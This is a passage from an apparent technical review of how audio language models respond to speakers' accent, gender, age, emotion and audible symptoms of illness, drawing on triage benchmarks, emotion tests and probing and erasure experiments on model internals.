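Average scores were about four to seven times as high when the models suggested hobbies as when they assessed job candidates. Some individual scores were much higher than the averages. DeSTA2.5, one of the models in the surgery experiment, scored 46 for gender when it suggested hobbies. It tended to suggest cooking or yoga to women and hiking or martial arts to men. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 means that 54% of the two groups' answers overlap, although they write that the answers barely overlap.

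The accent scores require more careful interpretation than the gender scores. The larger set has only about 68 speakers for each first language, with one recording each, so chance alone would produce some difference between the groups. For example, Step-Audio-2-mini's score of 5.6 for hobbies was significant, while a score of 16.4 for one of Google's Gemma models was not. The number of models with a significant result is a better guide than the average score, though it also depends on the amount of data.

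Every speaker in both accent sets learned English as a second language. *VIBE* can therefore show that a model treats Korean and Russian speakers differently, but not that it treats either group worse than native speakers. The score also doesn't show which group gets the worse answers. This matters for medical recommendations because a patient who should have had surgery is worse off without it, whereas one set of hobbies can be stereotyped without being worse than another.

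The low scores for job candidates may not carry over to medicine. As noted earlier, they were low partly because most models gave nearly everyone the same bland assessment, and a model that has to choose between treatments can't always do that. Medical recommendations do resemble the job task in requiring a professional judgement about what someone has said, and a patient's account of symptoms gives a model more to go on than the hobbies task, which offers little except the voice.

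### Exams and interviews

Accent seems to matter less when a question has a definite answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) turned 400 general exam questions into speech with American, British and Indian accents, as well as regional accents of Chinese and Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80% to 82% of the English questions correctly for every combination of accent and gender. Reading the answer options in reverse order lowered its accuracy by up to 4.5 points in English, more than any difference between accents.

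A model can be equally accurate across accents and still give different answers. Wei and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Across accents and genders, the models they tested mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Changes in opposite directions must have cancelled out, as in the invented surgery example. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because every accent needed a new recording.

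Agreement improved when two of the models had to transcribe the question before answering it. A model that misheard the question would probably have put the same mistakes in its transcript, so the improvement makes it more likely that the sound itself affected some answers. But asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step also raised agreement, by about 20% for accent, so transcribing may have helped simply by having the model write more before answering.

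Results are less reassuring when the model has to score the speaker. A University of Washington study tested models from Google and OpenAI on job interviews and tests in which everyone read the same script. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. This does not necessarily contradict the low bias scores for job candidates in *VIBE*, which had no native speakers to compare with. A model that marked down all six groups in *VIBE* equally would have received a bias score of zero.

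The Washington result is good evidence that accent can affect a judgement when the words are fixed, but a score is a judgement of the speaker, and accent may even be relevant if the test measures pronunciation. A medical recommendation should depend on the patient's condition. A model could mark down a Nigerian candidate's interview and still give a Nigerian patient the same advice as other patients with the same condition.

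### How many voices stand for an accent

The studies differ greatly in how many people represent each accent.

| Study | Voices per accent | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | 2 (one woman, one man) | Cloned |
| Wei and colleagues, main test | 2 (the same pair for every accent) | Synthetic |
| Wei and colleagues, extra English test | 1 | Cloned |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | 6 | Synthetic |
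| Lin and colleagues, smaller set | 4 | Human |
| Lin and colleagues, larger set | about 68 | Human |

A study with one voice for each accent and gender can't separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual speaker. Human raters found the answers to the Eastern European recordings less helpful (p < 0.001), but the same may not be true of answers to other Eastern European speakers.

Wei and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the same two synthetic voices for every accent, much like the matched guise described earlier. The comparison then depends on whether the software can produce the accents convincingly. Their annotators checked that the speech was accurate and intelligible, but this doesn't establish that the Indian accent sounded Indian. If that accent was weak, the models would seem less sensitive to accent than they are.

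Commercial synthetic voices do not always match their accent labels. For *It's not a representation of me* (2025), researchers played people voices from two companies that were labelled with the listeners' own accent, without telling them the label. Listeners agreed with Speechify's American label 98% of the time and its British label 90%. They disagreed more often with ElevenLabs' labels, and the African, Indian and Australian labels often did not match what people heard. An experiment that used such voices without checking them could report an effect of "African accents" based on speech that few Africans would recognise as theirs.

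### Accented triage conversations

*TriageSim* comes closest to a medical test of accent because it combines accented patients with a medical decision. Srirag and colleagues created 814 conversations (about 26 hours of audio) and added background sounds such as ringing phones and sirens. For the cases with a known answer, they asked models how urgently each patient needed care. They measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and larger mistakes lowered the score more.

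Agreement was low with both transcripts and recordings. On the Australasian Triage Scale, three text models averaged 0.33 with the original transcripts and 0.31 with Whisper's transcripts. On the Emergency Severity Index, used in the United States and elsewhere, they averaged 0.26 with the original transcripts and 0.25 with Whisper's. Voxtral, the only audio language model, received the recordings and scored 0.28 on the Australasian scale and 0.27 on the Emergency Severity Index. No model received the same conversation as both text and audio, so these figures can't isolate the effect of sound.

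The small drop between the two kinds of transcript suggests that recognition errors did little harm overall. But models that make poor decisions with a perfect transcript have less accuracy to lose, so the same errors might reduce a better model's accuracy more. The average could also hide a larger drop for the Middle Eastern voices, which had the highest word error rate. Srirag and colleagues do not report the triage results by accent.

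Comparing results across accents would not isolate the effect of accent. Each simulated patient has a country of origin, a level of English and a tendency to hesitate, and these traits affect both the patient's wording and the choice of voice. The patients also have different illnesses. If the models judged the Indian-accented patients less urgent, the cause could be their symptoms, their wording, the speech recogniser's mistakes or the sound of their voices.

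The code is public, so other researchers could adapt it. They would need to take one finished conversation, have several speakers of each accent read the patient's lines, and compare the urgency levels the same model assigns. Giving that model a transcript of each recording as well would help show whether misheard words caused any difference.

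## Emotion, breathlessness and other sounds of illness

A model that ignored the sound of speech could treat every accent equally, but it might miss an emergency. A stroke can slur speech, someone having a severe asthma attack may manage only a few words between breaths, and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can make a person drowsy and slow to answer.

A speaker's apparent age can matter for safety. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 questions that are reasonable from an adult but worrying from a child, such as how many sleeping pills to take. They warn that current models tend to give a child the same instructions as an adult because the models respond only to the words. A model that detected a child's voice could at least ask who was speaking.

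### The same words with and without symptoms

The triage benchmark *CliniCAST*, by Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), tests whether models use signs of illness in speech. It covers 12 conditions: asthma, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), laryngitis, whooping cough, sepsis, heart failure, dehydration, an underactive thyroid, stroke, Parkinson's disease and myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles. A language model wrote 25 short patient scripts for each condition.

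ElevenLabs speech software then read every script in eight voices, two each for young men, young women, old men and old women. Each voice read the script once plainly and once with added symptoms, such as wheezing, a wet cough, slurring or long pauses. This produced 2,400 pairs of recordings. Two lung specialists reviewed the scripts. Reviewers checked 300 of the recordings and found the symptoms audible and plausible.

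Fourteen models rated each recording on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The table shows how adding the symptoms changed the ratings, as a percentage of pairs. The last column is the difference between the "more urgent" and "less urgent" columns, in percentage points.

| Model | More urgent | Unchanged | Less urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
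| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 40.7 | 10.8 | +37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 44.4 | 11.6 | +32.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 | 51.2 | 9.3 | +30.3 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 28.8 | 67.2 | 4.0 | +24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6 | 62.0 | 8.0 | +21.5 |
| GPT-Audio | 22.6 | 67.7 | 9.7 | +12.9 |
| Phi-4 | 29.8 | 46.5 | 23.3 | +6.5 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 16.5 | 73.4 | 10.1 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 1.0 | 98.1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
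| Ultravox v0.5 | 28.2 | 42.5 | 28.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni (compressed) | 14.0 | 71.0 | 15.0 | −1.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 8.5 | 34.2 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.1 | 86.2 | 8.3 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.7 | 42.3 | 34.5 | −25.8 |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because the model gave unusable answers. Audio Flamingo 3 did so for nearly half of the pairs.

The difference between the numbers of raised and lowered ratings is a better guide than the total number of changes, because random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Ultravox changed its rating for 57% of pairs, but almost evenly in each direction, so most of its changes may be noise. The Gemini models clearly responded to the symptoms. Qwen2-Audio did too, but in the wrong direction, lowering the urgency about four times as often as it raised it. Kim and colleagues did not render the plain recordings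 a second time, so we don't know how often ratings would change without added symptoms.

An unchanged rating is sometimes correct. Laryngitis makes people hoarse but is rarely an emergency, and someone with Parkinson's disease may have spoken in a monotone for years. The results for individual conditions are therefore more informative. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model gave a more urgent rating when the symptoms were present.

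| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 77.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Asthma attack | 42.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 32.0 |
| Sepsis | 36.0 | 40.5 | 30.5 | 18.0 | 28.5 |
| Stroke | 31.5 | 54.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Laryngitis | 42.5 | 26.5 | 47.5 | 31.0 | 15.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash raised the urgency for nearly half of the hoarse patients but only 5% of those with slurred speech, and it left 94.5% of the stroke pairs unchanged. GPT-Audio lowered the urgency for 25% of the stroke pairs and raised it for fewer.

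Gemini 3 Flash may have rated the stroke patients as urgent from their words alone, which would leave little room for slurring to raise the rating. Kim and colleagues do not publish the ratings themselves, so this is hard to rule out. They removed the most telling keywords from eight of the 25 scripts for each condition, so comparing those eight with the other 17 would help test this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the urgency for 54% of the same stroke pairs, so at least one model could detect the slurring and had room to raise its rating.

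The instructions also made the task easier than in ordinary use. They told the models to consider sounds as well as words, and gave severe breathing difficulty and slurring as examples of reasons for a rating of 1 or 2. A patient describing symptoms to a general-purpose assistant would not normally include such guidance. When the researchers reworded the instructions in two ways for 50 recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with its original judgement about which patients were in severe distress 71% of the time with one version and 78% with the other.

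### Reassuring words, alarming sounds

Patients sometimes play down their symptoms. For a second task, Kim and colleagues wrote 11 sentences that all meant roughly "I'm fine". They combined each sentence with the symptoms of each condition in all eight voices, which gave 1,056 recordings, and asked five models whether the speaker's claim was consistent with the sound.

Gemini 3 Flash reported a mismatch in 74.2% of the recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.3%, GPT-Audio in 29.0% and GPT-Audio-Mini in 22.5%. Across the five models, the rate was 97.7% for whooping cough, 91.4% for pneumonia, 50.0% for asthma, 33.4% for stroke and 19.8% for sepsis.

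The researchers attribute the low rates to "text dominance", a tendency to follow the words when the sound contradicts them. That may be part of the reason, but the instructions probably contributed too, because they listed coughing, wheezing, gasping and laboured breathing as signs of distress, but not slurring or drowsiness. The two conditions with the highest rates both involve obvious coughing. Some pairings were also not real contradictions, because a person with a hoarse or monotonous voice can truthfully say they feel fine.

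Every recording in this task had a mismatch as its correct answer, so a model that always reported one would score 100%. Gemini 3 Flash might be good at detecting distress, or it might report a mismatch for many healthy speakers too. The same sentences without symptoms would separate the two:

useful detection = mismatches reported with symptoms − mismatches reported without symptoms

If Gemini 3 Flash also reported a mismatch for 60% of healthy recordings, for example, its detection rate would be only about 14 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. A triage system that sends too many healthy people to hospital also delays care for others.

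### Age and gender in the triage results

Kim and colleagues found weak interactions between age and gender and conclude that the main problem is poor use of sound "rather than demographic bias". Their main test does not support that conclusion, because it measures something much narrower:

interaction = (men's shift − women's shift among old voices) − (men's shift − women's shift among young voices)

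The "shift" is the percentage of pairs that became more urgent minus the percentage that became less urgent. Suppose symptoms produce a shift of 40 points for men and 10 points for women, at both ages. The model responds far more strongly to symptoms in men, but the interaction is 30 − 30 = 0 because the gap between men and women is 30 points at both ages.

Of the 158 interaction tests that the researchers could calculate for the triage task, five gave a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance. But each test compares four groups of only 50 pairs, and many of those pairs had no change in rating, so a real interaction could easily go undetected.

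The appendix gives the more useful comparison. Across all 14 models, symptoms made the rating more urgent in 24.3% of pairs with male voices and 22.1% of pairs with female voices. The shift was 11.0 points for male voices and 9.1 for female voices, compared with 9.9 for young voices and 10.2 for old voices.

These differences are small, which is some evidence against a large average bias in how models respond to symptoms. But the share of pairs that became more urgent was higher for male voices in all 12 conditions. Every condition used the same four male and four female voices, so the pattern could come from one or two unusual voices, or from software that renders symptoms more clearly in some voices than in others. Kim and colleagues do not report male and female results separately for each model, so the totals could also hide larger gaps in individual models.

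There is a more basic gap in the analysis. The shift shows how much a model's rating changes when symptoms appear, but not how urgent the rating is. Consider an invented model that gives these ratings:

| Voice | Without symptoms | With symptoms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 3 | 2 | One level more urgent |
| Female | 4 | 3 | One level more urgent |

A model could respond equally to symptoms in men and women but always rate women as one level less urgent than men who say the same words. The published results would not reveal this. Checking for it would require the average rating for each of the eight voices, with and without symptoms, which the researchers can calculate because every model rated every recording. Four voices in each group are just enough for a permutation test to reach significance.

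### Emotion in the words and in the voice

In the surgery experiment, emotional style barely changed most models' recommendations. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether audio language models detect emotion in a voice or infer it from the words. Part of the test uses neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", that actors recorded in different emotions.

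From the recordings alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct emotion 34.9% of the time. To judge whether that is good, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy a model would get if it gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to recordings at random:

expected accuracy = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

Here p is the share of a model's answers that name a given emotion, and q is the share of recordings that express it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the result is 12.8%, so the model got some information from the voice, but it labeled many emotional recordings neutral.

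Adding the neutral transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 34.0% to 19.8%. Qwen apparently gave the neutral words so much weight that they hid the emotion it had detected in the sound. For laughter, sighs and other wordless sounds, the five audio models were right only 15.7% to 22.7% of the time.

Models do even worse when the words suggest the wrong emotion. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on synthetic speech in which the voice and words conflict, such as a sad voice describing something happy. No model identified the voice's emotion more than 14.6% of the time, while guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time. Scores below chance suggest that the models were following the words. When the written instructions also described the wrong emotion, accuracy was at most 3.4%.

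GPT-4o's audio model was an extreme case, naming the emotion correctly 93.6% of the time when the instructions stated it, but 0.1% of the time when both the instructions and the spoken words pointed to another emotion. If a triage note described a patient as calm, a model like this might also label the patient calm, however distressed the patient sounded.

Human listeners also had difficulty with emotion, identifying it correctly in 51.7% of a sample of these recordings, but they identified the speaker's age or gender every time. Most of the models were also better at identifying age and gender than emotion. When the words suggested a different kind of speaker, the models were right about age or gender in 33% to 73% of recordings, except for GPT-4o's audio model, which was almost never right. This is worrying for medicine because a model could miss distress in a patient's voice and still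 be influenced by the patient's apparent age or gender.

Written claims can also override those traits. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings with text that contradicted the speaker's emotion, identity or sarcasm. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. If the same holds for medical cases, stating a patient's age and sex in writing might reduce the influence of a misleading voice, but a wrong entry in the patient's record could also override correct cues in the recording.

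Hearing the recording can also make a model less accurate at recognizing emotion. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on transcripts with and without the recordings. For acted sentences written to express an emotion, adding the recording raised accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3% with simple instructions and from 81.4% to 90.7% with detailed ones. For dialogue from the television series *Friends*, it lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 58.0% with simple instructions and from 60.6% to 54.0% with detailed ones, even though the detailed instructions explained how to handle conflicts between words and voice.

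A patient's conversation with a doctor is probably more like the dialogue than the acted sentences, because the emotion in a conversation also depends on what was said earlier. But Jing and Laban presented each line of dialogue on its own, so a model that received the whole conversation might do better.

### Pain and distress

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) reports the best test with real symptoms. It uses recordings of 51 people, some made while the speaker held a hand in nearly freezing water. The speakers read neutral sentences aloud and also rated their pain aloud from 1 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as pain.

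Seven models, including gpt-realtime and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were asked whether each speaker was in pain. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy for people with pain and for people without, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The models could recognise pain when the speaker stated it, but not from the voice alone. They scored between 89.1% and 99.7% on the spoken ratings and between 48.1% and 50.2% on the neutral sentences.

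Letting the models compare two recordings of the same person reading the same sentence did not help them much. Gpt-realtime chose the second recording as the one with more pain in all 208 comparisons. For single recordings, most models almost always answered "no pain", but gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85.0% of the recordings without pain. When it received only the transcripts of the neutral sentences, it answered "pain" for 6.3%. Gpt-realtime reported pain more often from audio than from transcripts whether or not the speaker had any, which is a modality shift like those in the surgery experiment.

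Pain is also hard to detect from these recordings with other methods. A simple classifier using 88 measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, scored 65.7%. That is higher than any of the audio language models scored, but too low for deciding whether a patient needs treatment. A doctor would have other evidence, including the patient's face, movements and answers to questions.

Emotion can be much easier to detect with a specialised system. *SpeechDx* (2026) compares audio encoders using AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one emotion task, an encoder designed for emotion scored 0.98 and Whisper scored 0.87. The recordings therefore contained plenty of information about emotion, although the specialised encoder may have trained on similar material. On a depression task, the highest reported score was 0.65, with a margin of error that included 0.5.

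These results suggest that models fail for two reasons. For depression, and to some extent pain, the sound may not contain enough information for a confident judgement. For emotion, the information is often there, but general-purpose models use it poorly. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) reports that this information is often still present inside the model but doesn't fully affect the answer. *ListenCare* found that, in long clinical conversations, even the strongest of five open models struggled with questions that depended on the sound itself.

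The results for distress in therapy are more encouraging. *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,802 patient turns from 96 YouTube demonstrations of cognitive behavioural therapy. Ten open models rated the patient's distress from 1 to 5. Adding the recording to the transcript made the ratings more accurate for eight models, and the improvement was statistically significant for four. The benefit was clearest when a patient's words and voice diverged, which is also where models did worst in the emotion tests.

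Part of the benefit may come from how Hu and colleagues produced the correct answers. They had another audio language model describe each patient's emotional state, then converted the description into a score. The models may have moved closer to the describing model's tendencies rather than to the patient's true distress. As a check, five experts rated 194 of the turns. Their consensus was within one level of the score for 81.4% of those turns, but the experts agreed only moderately with one another. The recordings were also role-plays and case demonstrations made for teaching, and people acting out distress may express it more clearly than real patients.

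## What a model keeps about the speaker, and what it uses

A voice can change a model's recommendation only if the model's internal states contain information about the voice and the answer depends on that information. Researchers can examine the internal states of open models directly, and they have found strong evidence that the states contain information about some of the speaker's traits, especially gender. How much the answers depend on that information is harder to establish, and it seems to vary a lot between models.

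### Probing for speaker traits

Each layer of a model turns the recording into a new set of vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about the speaker from one layer's vectors, while leaving the model itself unchanged. They usually average the vectors over the whole recording to get a single vector, h, and calculate

scores = Wh + b

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and each possible label gets one score. Training adjusts W and b until the correct label tends to score highest. If the probe then works on new recordings, the layer contains information about the trait.

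In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, which Qwen2-Audio also uses. Their best gender probe was right for 94.6% of 500 test recordings. When asked for the speaker's gender, Qwen2-Audio was right only 87.8% of the time, so the encoder contained information that the answers did not reflect. A probe for four accents (Indian, New Zealand, South African and Welsh Valleys) was right 97.0% of the time.

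*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) reports lower scores for accent with a smaller encoder, Whisper-medium. The recordings came from Common Voice, and no volunteer appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the paper's best results as macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each group, macro-F1 combines the share of members that the probe finds with how often it is right when it names that group. These group scores are then averaged, so small groups count as much as large ones.

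| Trait | Best probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender (2 groups) | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| Accent (5 groups) | 0.696 | 0.190 |
| Age (5 groups) | 0.397 | 0.199 |

The age groups ran from teens to fifties, so this probe was never tested on anyone over 60, the group that mattered in the surgery experiment. It might separate people in their twenties from people in their sixties better than it separates people in neighbouring decades.

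Whisper also keeps information about pitch. Billa found that a probe on a late layer could explain 67% of the variation in pitch. Encoders that learn without transcripts keep similar information. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 11 of these encoders in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. They could identify gender about 99% of the time and classify pitch as high, normal or low about 93% of the time.

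Chiu and colleagues also describe a dilemma in choosing a probe. A more powerful probe may find information that a simple one misses because the layer stores it in a complicated form. But much of the more powerful probe's accuracy could then come from its own computation. Most of the studies here use linear probes, so a low score doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Through the language model's layers

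Information about the voice may fade as the encoder's vectors pass through the many layers of the language model. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness*, Yang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to tell children from adults, men from women, and one emotion from another. The probes were accurate in the first seven of the 28 language-model layers, then got steadily worse and ended close to chance. Probes for what the speaker was asking the model to do became much more accurate in the eighth layer, where the information about the voice began to fade.

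The same study compared the effect of stating an age with the effect of sounding that age. When a synthetic voice began a question with "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", the model's internal states for the two versions diverged from the eighth layer onwards. When a child and an adult asked the question without stating their age, the states became more alike over the next several layers. A patient's stated age may therefore affect these models' processing much more than how old the patient sounds.

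The results were different for Google's Gemma-4-12B, which has no encoder. Rahul and colleagues probed all 48 of its layers with 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences. They used different speakers for training and testing, except when the task was to identify the speaker. They also trained control probes on shuffled labels.

| Trait | Best result | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (macro-F1) | 0.998, layer 8 | 0.998 |
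| Pitch (share of variation explained) | 0.93, layer 4 | 0.24 |
| Speaker identity (accuracy) | 99.7%, layer 6 | 0.4% |

The final-layer figure for gender is a little uncertain because Rahul and colleagues also report that the score stayed within 5% of its peak only up to layer 33. Either the score dipped and recovered, or one of the figures is wrong. They still describe gender as strongly decodable at the final layer, but that layer contained almost nothing that could identify the individual speaker. The speaker's dialect region was hard to recover at any layer, with a best score of 0.25 for eight regions.

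The different results for gender may come from the models' designs, but the methods differ too. Yang and colleagues used only 100 recordings for each trait value, such as "child" or "adult", and a probe with little training data can miss a weak signal. Other work on Qwen2.5-Omni also makes it unlikely that the model loses all information about gender. Li and colleagues recovered about half of the variation in pitch from its final layers, and pitch is a strong clue to gender. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) found that a probe at the final layer of Ultravox, another open audio language model, identified speakers at 22 times the chance rate. It also found that the language model roughly doubled the information about words while reducing the information about who was speaking.

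Researchers can also examine the layers without training a probe. A language model ends with a matrix that converts its final internal state into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that matrix to earlier layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on three models with prompts such as "The speaker's gender is" and checked whether "male" or "female" scored higher at each layer.

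In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, gender was most readable in the middle-to-late layers and less so afterwards. When a model got a trait wrong, the correct answer had often been readable in intermediate layers and then faded. *AudioLens* also blocked the last word of the prompt from drawing directly on the audio. Accuracy usually fell sharply, so the models were retrieving the trait from the recording when they had to name it. This result leaves open whether a model would also retrieve the patient's gender when answering a question about surgery, where it doesn't have to name it.

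### Comparing a model with its own cascade

Billa compared audio language models with cascades to study what the answers depend on. According to the Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis, when the transcript contains everything needed for the correct answer, an audio language model should behave like a cascade built on the same language model and make the same mistakes.

Billa states the condition as I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0, where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. This is conditional mutual information: how much the audio still reveals about the correct answer to someone who already has the transcript. It equals the acoustic surplus described earlier. Because the transcript comes from the audio, having both reveals no more than having the audio alone, so

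I(A; Y) = I(T; Y) + I(A; Y | T)

and subtracting I(T; Y) from both sides gives the surplus. Suppose half of all callers who say "I feel a bit strange" need an ambulance, and slurring shows which half. The transcript leaves one yes-or-no question open, and the recording settles it, so the conditional mutual information is one bit.

Billa argues that when this quantity is zero, any model that recovers the transcript "will necessarily produce the same downstream predictions". That holds only if the model ignores the rest of the audio. Bias concerns the model's own answer, M, rather than the correct answer, Y. When a model has a speaker effect, its answer depends on something in the voice that has no bearing on the correct one, so I(A; M | T) is above zero even when I(A; Y | T) is zero. The hypothesis therefore describes how a model should behave, and only an experiment can test whether it does.

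Billa built a cascade for each open model by combining Whisper with the language model inside it: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. Using the same language model matters because two language models can disagree about a text for reasons unrelated to sound. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade was 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model and 0.78 when it used the same one. These figures are Cohen's kappa:

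κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table gives the agreement between each model and its matched cascade.

| Task | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox and its cascade gave the same answer about 95% of the time, based on a kappa of 0.93 and the 25% agreement expected by chance with four equally common news topics. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those mistakes came from how the language model handled the text.

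Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade, but that doesn't show that it used the voice well, or at all. Its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8%, where guessing would get about half right. The difference could also come from audio training changing how its language model handles words, or from mishearings that differ from Whisper's. On emotion, Billa's strongest cascade was right 51.8% of the time without access to the voice, compared with 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 39.8% for Ultravox.

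The experiment compares systems rather than voices. The news and review tasks used six synthetic voices, and testing for bias would require comparing one model's answers across them. High agreement with a cascade still limits how much those answers could differ. If Ultravox matches its cascade on 95% of news stories, and the cascade's transcripts barely depend on the speaker, the voice can't be changing many of Ultravox's answers. But sorting news is an easy task with few borderline cases. Decisions about surgery may have many, so the voice could change more of them.

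### Reading and erasing the words

Billa then used the logit lens to look for words inside the models. In Ultravox, 34% of the words decoded from a late layer appeared in the correct transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", that layer yielded "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio's words were more fragmented, and the share that matched the transcript peaked at about 23%.

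Billa used the logit lens to read words out of Ultravox and gave them to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy's answers matched Ultravox's almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), since a word like "football" is often enough to identify the topic. On reviews, the kappa was only 0.14, probably because the readout loses small words such as "not". Either Ultravox uses a fuller version of the text than the logit lens can recover, or it uses other information as well.

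To find out which information the models need, Billa erased selected information from their internal states. The method, LEACE, removes the directions in a layer's vectors that let a linear classifier predict a property such as pitch, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Billa applied it to nine layers at once. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Information removed | Ultravox: news | Ultravox: emotion | Qwen2-Audio: news | Qwen2-Audio: emotion |
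|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 40.8 | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| Text (159 directions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pitch and loudness (2 directions) | 70.0 | 37.7 | 75.1 | 25.5 |
| Random (159 directions) | 78.9 | 18.9 | 74.0 | 19.1 |

Removing the text directions destroyed performance on every task, while removing the same number of random directions did much less harm on the news task. This is good evidence that both models depend on an internal form of the text. But a model that had lost only the words could still guess the topic correctly about 25% of the time. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers, so the erasure probably damaged more than their record of what the speaker said.

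The results for pitch and loudness are harder to interpret. Billa concludes that Ultravox has this information but hardly uses it, because erasing it lowered accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 points. But the same erasure lowered accuracy on news by 12.9 points, although the topic of a story doesn't depend on the reader's pitch. Billa suggests that the probe may have picked up artefacts of the synthetic voices, which the news task used but the emotion task didn't. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing pitch and loudness also damaged the text, a sign of the overlap between voice and meaning that Shamsaie and Modarressi's leakage theorem describes. Random erasure hurt emotion recognition even more in both models, so the emotion scores are weak evidence about pitch in particular.

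Pitch and loudness are also only part of a voice, and Billa did not erase gender, age or accent. Billa measured accuracy, which can stay the same while a gap between groups grows or shrinks. A more direct test of bias would be to erase the gender directions and check whether the difference in recommendations between male and female voices disappears.

### Information without influence

A model's internal state can contain a trait that has no effect on its answer. In a toy model, the state might consist of just two numbers: s for the severity of the symptoms and v for the voice, which is 1 for a female voice and −1 for a male one. If the model calculates

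score for surgery = 2s + 0 × v

a probe could identify the speaker's gender every time, but changing the voice would never change the score. In a real model, the equivalent weights are spread across many layers, so researchers have to change the internal state and observe what happens.

Bourrel and colleagues added a vector to speech recognisers' internal states for recordings from one group, to make them resemble those of another group that the recogniser transcribed more accurately. In one test with Whisper, this raised the share of recordings that a probe assigned to the other gender from 5.5% to 99.9%, but the word error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points. In Wav2Vec2, they moved the internal states for men's recordings towards those for women's. The probe's answers changed almost as completely, and the word error rate rose slightly. A probe may rely on a direction that the rest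 of the model barely uses, so a change in what the probe detects is weak evidence that the output will change.

Other interventions do change answers. Peng and Nuchged studied emotion and intonation in four audio language models. DeSTA2.5's internal states separated spoken questions from statements perfectly, but the model called every recording a statement unless the prompt described the intonation in writing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they added a vector pointing from the average neutral state to the average angry one, and the model went from recognising 36.6% of angry recordings to recognising 100%. When the added vector was strong enough, the model also labelled some neutral recordings angry, so the intervention shifted answers towards "angry" rather than restoring the model's ability to tell emotions apart. Still, the experiment shows that a state the model normally underuses can affect its answer.

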